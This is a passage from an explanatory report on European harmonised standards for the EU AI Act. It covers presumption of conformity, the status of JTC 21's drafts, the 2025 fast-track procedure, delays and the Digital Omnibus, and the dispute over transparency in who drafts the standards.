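| CWA | No | The same, and perhaps who took part in the workshop |

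The company can use any of the last four as evidence in its technical documentation. Under point 7 of Annex IV, that documentation must list the cited harmonised standards the company has applied. If it has applied none, it must describe in detail how it meets the requirements and list the other standards and specifications it has used. An authority may well give more weight to an EN that 34 countries have voted on, but the Act does not rank the four documents.

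Why an EN has no citation also matters. If the Commission is still assessing the standard, a company may reasonably expect a citation and start using the standard early. If the Commission has refused to cite it because it falls short of the Act, the company will need to make up for the shortcomings.

### Other routes to a presumption

A harmonised EN is the only type of CEN or CENELEC document that can give a presumption of conformity. The Act also provides several other routes to the presumption, so the European Commission overstates the point when it compares harmonised standards with codes of practice and calls the presumption "unique to harmonised standards".

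Article 41 lets the Commission adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications, which give the same presumption of conformity as a cited harmonised standard. The Commission can do this only if it has requested a harmonised standard and the standards bodies reject the request, miss the deadline, or deliver a standard that does not match the request or sufficiently address fundamental rights. There must also be no cited standard covering the requirements, and none expected to be cited within a reasonable period. Common specifications are somewhat less voluntary than a standard, because a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the common specifications or the overlapping parts.

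Under Article 42(1), a system is presumed to meet Article 10(4) if the provider has trained and tested it on data reflecting the setting where people will use it, even if the provider has applied no standard. The presumption covers only that paragraph of Article 10, so the provider still has to show that the system meets the others.

Under Article 42(2), a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme gives a presumption of conformity with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them and provided the Official Journal lists the scheme. The Omnibus added a route through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The AI Act treats a system that meets the conditions in that law as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act may therefore become useful to AI providers. The first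 one came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. Neither route covers Article 15's accuracy or robustness requirements.

Codes of practice do not give a presumption of conformity. The European Union confirmed this in the Omnibus, which describes their legal effect as limited. Providers of general-purpose AI models can still rely on an adequate code to show that they comply with their duties.

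In October 2026 the Commission proposed revising the EU's standardisation rules, including the use of interim outputs to support conformity. This could mean much less than giving a presumption of conformity, since a provider can already use a draft or a TS as evidence. The EU would have to widen the definition of a harmonised standard or change Article 40(1) before a document other than an EN could give the presumption. The Parliament and the Council would have to agree to either change.

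## Which AI documents exist, and how far along are the rest?

By July 2026, JTC 21 had published 18 documents and was working on another 35, according to ILNAS. Of its main publications, only EN 18286, on quality management, responds to the Commission's request for AI Act standards. The standards on risk management, data, human oversight and most other technical duties were still drafts.

### What the Commission requested

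The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, through decision C(2023)3215, when the AI Act was still a proposal. The final text was published in July 2024, and in June 2025 the Commission adapted its request to it through a second decision, C(2025)3871. CEN-CENELEC call the two decisions M/593 and M/613 and describe the second as an amendment, although it formally repeals and replaces the first.

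The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) covers ten subjects, from risk management to conformity assessment. For the first nine, the Commission requests harmonised standards and, "if necessary", other European deliverables such as a TS. For conformity assessment it will accept either, so CEN and CENELEC could meet that part of the request with a TS alone, although JTC 21 is drafting an EN on it.

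The request also narrows some of the questions Article 15 leaves open. It defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for, and treats statistical accuracy as only one possible metric. The standards must require providers to choose, declare and validate their metrics in light of the risks to people. In the earlier recruitment example, the company could use its software's 91% agreement with recruiters as a metric, but it would have to show that this is an appropriate measure.

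The Commission expects the standards, particularly the one on quality management, to fully cover technical documentation (Article 11), even though it is not a separate subject. Annex ZA of EN 18286 lists only the first sentence of Article 11(1), so other standards will have to cover the rest of the article.

Sources differ on the deadline. One copy of the 2025 decision gives 31 August 2025, only ten weeks after the Commission adopted it. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides from JTC 21's Danish secretariat, gives August 2026. The later date is more plausible because the decision also requires progress reports every three months and does not expire until 28 February 2027.

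### The standards meant to support the Act

These are the main documents on the subjects the Commission requested, with their status in ILNAS's July 2026 list. The article numbers come from matching the documents' titles to that request, so the finished standards may cover somewhat more or less than those articles.

| Document | Subject | Article of the AI Act | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
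| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management | 17 | Published, and cited in October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Draft |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | Draft |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | 10 | Draft |
| prEN 18229-1 | Trustworthiness framework: logging | 12 | Draft |
| prEN 18229-2 | Trustworthiness framework: transparency | 13 | Draft |
| prEN 18229-3 | Trustworthiness framework: human oversight | 14 | Draft |
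| prEN 18281 | Evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems | 15 | Draft |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Draft |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment framework | 43 | Draft |

The prefix "prEN" covers everything from an early draft to one that has passed its public Enquiry, so two documents with the same status here may be many months apart in development.

No title in the list mentions robustness, and the only one on accuracy is about computer vision. ILNAS lists only major documents, so JTC 21 may have other drafts on these subjects. Some of the material may come from ISO and IEC, whose joint AI subcommittee is writing standards on evaluating language-processing systems (ISO/IEC 23282) and on logging (ISO/IEC 24970). ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that JTC 21's delivery calendar of late 2025 included assumptions about when supporting ISO/IEC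 standards would be ready. A delay in those standards could therefore hold up the European work.

If the Commission cited every standard in the table but nothing covered robustness, that gap alone would mean the maker of a face recognition system still needed a notified body.

### Reports, specifications and a workshop agreement

JTC 21's main published TRs are CEN/CLC/TR 17894:2024 on conformity assessment, CEN/CLC/TR 18115:2024 on data governance and quality, and CEN/CLC/TR 18145:2025 on environmentally sustainable AI. The committee is now drafting ENs on the first two subjects. A provider waiting for prEN 18284 can read TR 18115 for background.

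ILNAS lists no published TS and two in preparation, one on tools for handling ethical issues during an AI system's life cycle and one on training organisations in AI ethics. JTC 21 is also preparing TRs on assessing the impact of AI on fundamental rights and on managing risk in critical digital infrastructure, as well as a checklist for AI risk management.

Another planned TR, CEN/CLC/TR 18347, is an overview of the AI Act standards. The project began on 17 October 2025 in JTC 21's strategic advisory group, according to DIN's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*. The report will explain how the standards relate to each other and to the Act, and set out the key terms. According to its abstract, which StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* also reproduces, the document "will not lead to presumption of conformity". No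 TR can create that presumption, but the warning is useful because a buyer who sees "standards in support of the EU AI Act" in the title could mistake the report for one of those standards.

JTC 21 has also published EN 18274:2026, which sets competence requirements for professional AI ethicists. This is not one of the ten subjects in the request, so an employer that hires an ethicist who meets the standard is unlikely to gain a presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

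The Workshop Agreement CWA 18398:2026, *AI Professional Role Profiles and Educational Profiles*, covers a similar subject. CEN-CENELEC's *CWA Download Area* lists it among agreements from publicly funded European projects. The page gives the project behind most of these agreements, such as s-X-AIPI for CWA 18211:2025 on AI in the process industry, but gives none for CWA 18398. A university that wants to base a course on the profiles should therefore check the document itself to find out who agreed on them.

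### Why the standards are late

CEN and CENELEC originally had until April 2025 to deliver the standards, but by September 2024 they had told the Commission of significant delays. A year later, the secretariat expected the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. At that point, the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, so companies would have had little or no time to use the standards before they had to comply.

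In its slides for the Council of the EU, the secretariat gave three main reasons for the delay: the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, reaching consensus among many interests took time, and many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. The timing of the first request probably also contributed, since JTC 21 had to start work before it knew the final wording of the law.

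In February 2025 about a dozen EU officials reviewed all the drafts, as the European Commission later told the Ombudsman. They found problems with the level of detail in the requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. If the Commission had waited for finished standards before checking them, it might have had to refuse to cite some.

### The October 2025 fast track

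CEN and CENELEC's Technical Boards met from 14 to 16 October 2025 and agreed on exceptional measures to make the standards available by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes how they work:

1. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 finishes six of the most delayed drafts.
2. The working group responsible for each draft receives it for information and final comments.
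3. The draft goes to public Enquiry in the usual way.
4. If the result is positive, CEN and CENELEC skip the Formal Vote and publish the standard.
5. JTC 21 deals with the comments from the Enquiry in the next edition, which it starts preparing immediately after publication.

The last step differs most from normal practice, in which a committee deals with the comments before publication. Under the fast track, if a company pointed out during the Enquiry that a test for bias gives misleading results on small groups, the first edition would still contain that test.

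Several members of JTC 21 objected that a smaller drafting group and fewer steps would weaken consensus and could have serious unintended consequences, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a summary of the dispute by the law firm CMS. The fast-tracked drafts cover trustworthiness, datasets and bias, where agreement had been particularly difficult.

CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary, that the working groups would see every draft, and that the Enquiry would remain open to all national members and stakeholders. This reasonably answers the complaint about the drafting group, since somebody has to finish a disputed text and a majority vote of the national members can still reject it. It answers the complaint about consensus less well, because comments made during the Enquiry cannot change the first edition. Members who think a flaw is serious have to vote against the whole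 draft, which could make the fast track slower than its supporters hope.

ETUC reported in December 2025 that JTC 21 had also presented a tighter calendar, with strict time limits for resolving comments, at a plenary meeting in Copenhagen. EN 18286 apparently had a Formal Vote, so it provides little evidence of how well skipping that vote works.

### What the delay changed

The legislators postponed the high-risk duties in the Digital Omnibus partly because the standards were late. They also cited missing guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities, so the duties might have been postponed beyond the original date of 2 August 2026 even if the standards had been ready on time.

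The postponement gives JTC 21 less time than it appears to. EN 18286 took 349 days from the start of its Enquiry to its citation. At the same pace, a draft would have to enter Enquiry by about 18 December 2026 for the Commission to cite it before the duties apply to Annex III systems on 2 December 2027. Even then, companies would have almost no time to adapt. Skipping the Formal Vote would save some weeks, but the Commission would still have to assess the standard. Any draft only now entering Enquiry is also likely to miss the request's expiry on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace the request again.

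The delay also affects which systems have to comply at all. Under Article 111(2), a type of high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin can generally stay there without complying until its design changes significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that this covers new units of the same model, as long as the provider lawfully sold at least one unit before the relevant date. A recruitment product that first goes on sale in November 2027 should therefore qualify for this exemption, although it would have had to comply under the original timetable.

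Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) studied how companies, especially start-ups and small firms, were preparing for the standards. They interviewed 23 leading European organisations that develop AI in depth, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing, in sectors such as healthcare, finance, manufacturing and legal technology. The study also covered standards under other product safety laws. Such interviews are good for finding out what difficulties companies face, but a sample of 23 leading developers can't be used to measure how common each difficulty is. A ten-person company without a lawyer may well have a harder time than most of those interviewed. The study dates from March 2025, before JTC 21 had drafts ready for public comment, so the interviewees were preparing for standards whose content could still change.

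EU policy has since moved somewhat in favour of smaller firms. Under the 2025 request, CEN and CENELEC must take these firms' costs into account, especially in quality management and conformity assessment. The Omnibus lets all small and medium-sized enterprises set up a quality management system in a simplified way, an option previously open only to microenterprises. Following JTC 21's work still takes staff time, which is a heavier burden for firms with few staff.

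### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, argues that large technology companies are writing the rules for their own products. Its *Bias baked in* (2025) objects that this work happens behind closed doors, even where the standards concern fundamental rights. In July 2025 the group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings, make consultants disclose their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests.

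The evidence on JTC 21's membership looks contradictory. Kroet reported in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (2025) that the campaign group identified 143 members, 55% of whom represented companies (54) or consultancies (24). The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no official figures, but cited a March 2025 questionnaire by JTC 21's inclusiveness group in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

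Both figures could be right. Companies account for only 38% of the campaign group's count, so the result depends heavily on whether consultants count as independent. A consultant may work for the same technology companies that already have their own experts taking part, which is why the campaign group wants to know who consultants' clients are. Some people may also not have answered the questionnaire. Neither figure measures influence very well, since an expert who writes a first draft can have more influence than several who attend occasionally.

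In its reply, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the work closely and check the finished standards, but said that CEN and CENELEC are responsible for their technical content. Seven officials from its digital department follow JTC 21. The Commission added that the EU funds the four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, trade unions and environmental groups in standardisation. The small firms' association, SBS, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The environmental organisation, ECOS, is less active.

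The Commission rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups. Those rules require members to have no conflict of interest, which would exclude AI providers and much of the technical expertise. That is a good reason not to adopt the rules in full, but it does not justify keeping the experts' affiliations secret, since publishing them would exclude nobody. The Commission said it did not have the affiliations itself, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

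The Commission argued that the public's right to read cited standards does not extend to minutes and drafts, because a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited. It added that disclosing these documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. Anjinho noted in the European Ombudsman's letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court of Justice has not settled this point. The Court's 2024 judgment concerned finished standards and left open whether the public has a similar interest in agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

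Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of their standards before approving them. In the request announced two days later, Anjinho nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use its means to make their procedures more transparent. The Commission will soon have an opportunity, because the Omnibus requires it to request further AI standards work. It could ask for the experts' affiliations as part of the reporting on that request.
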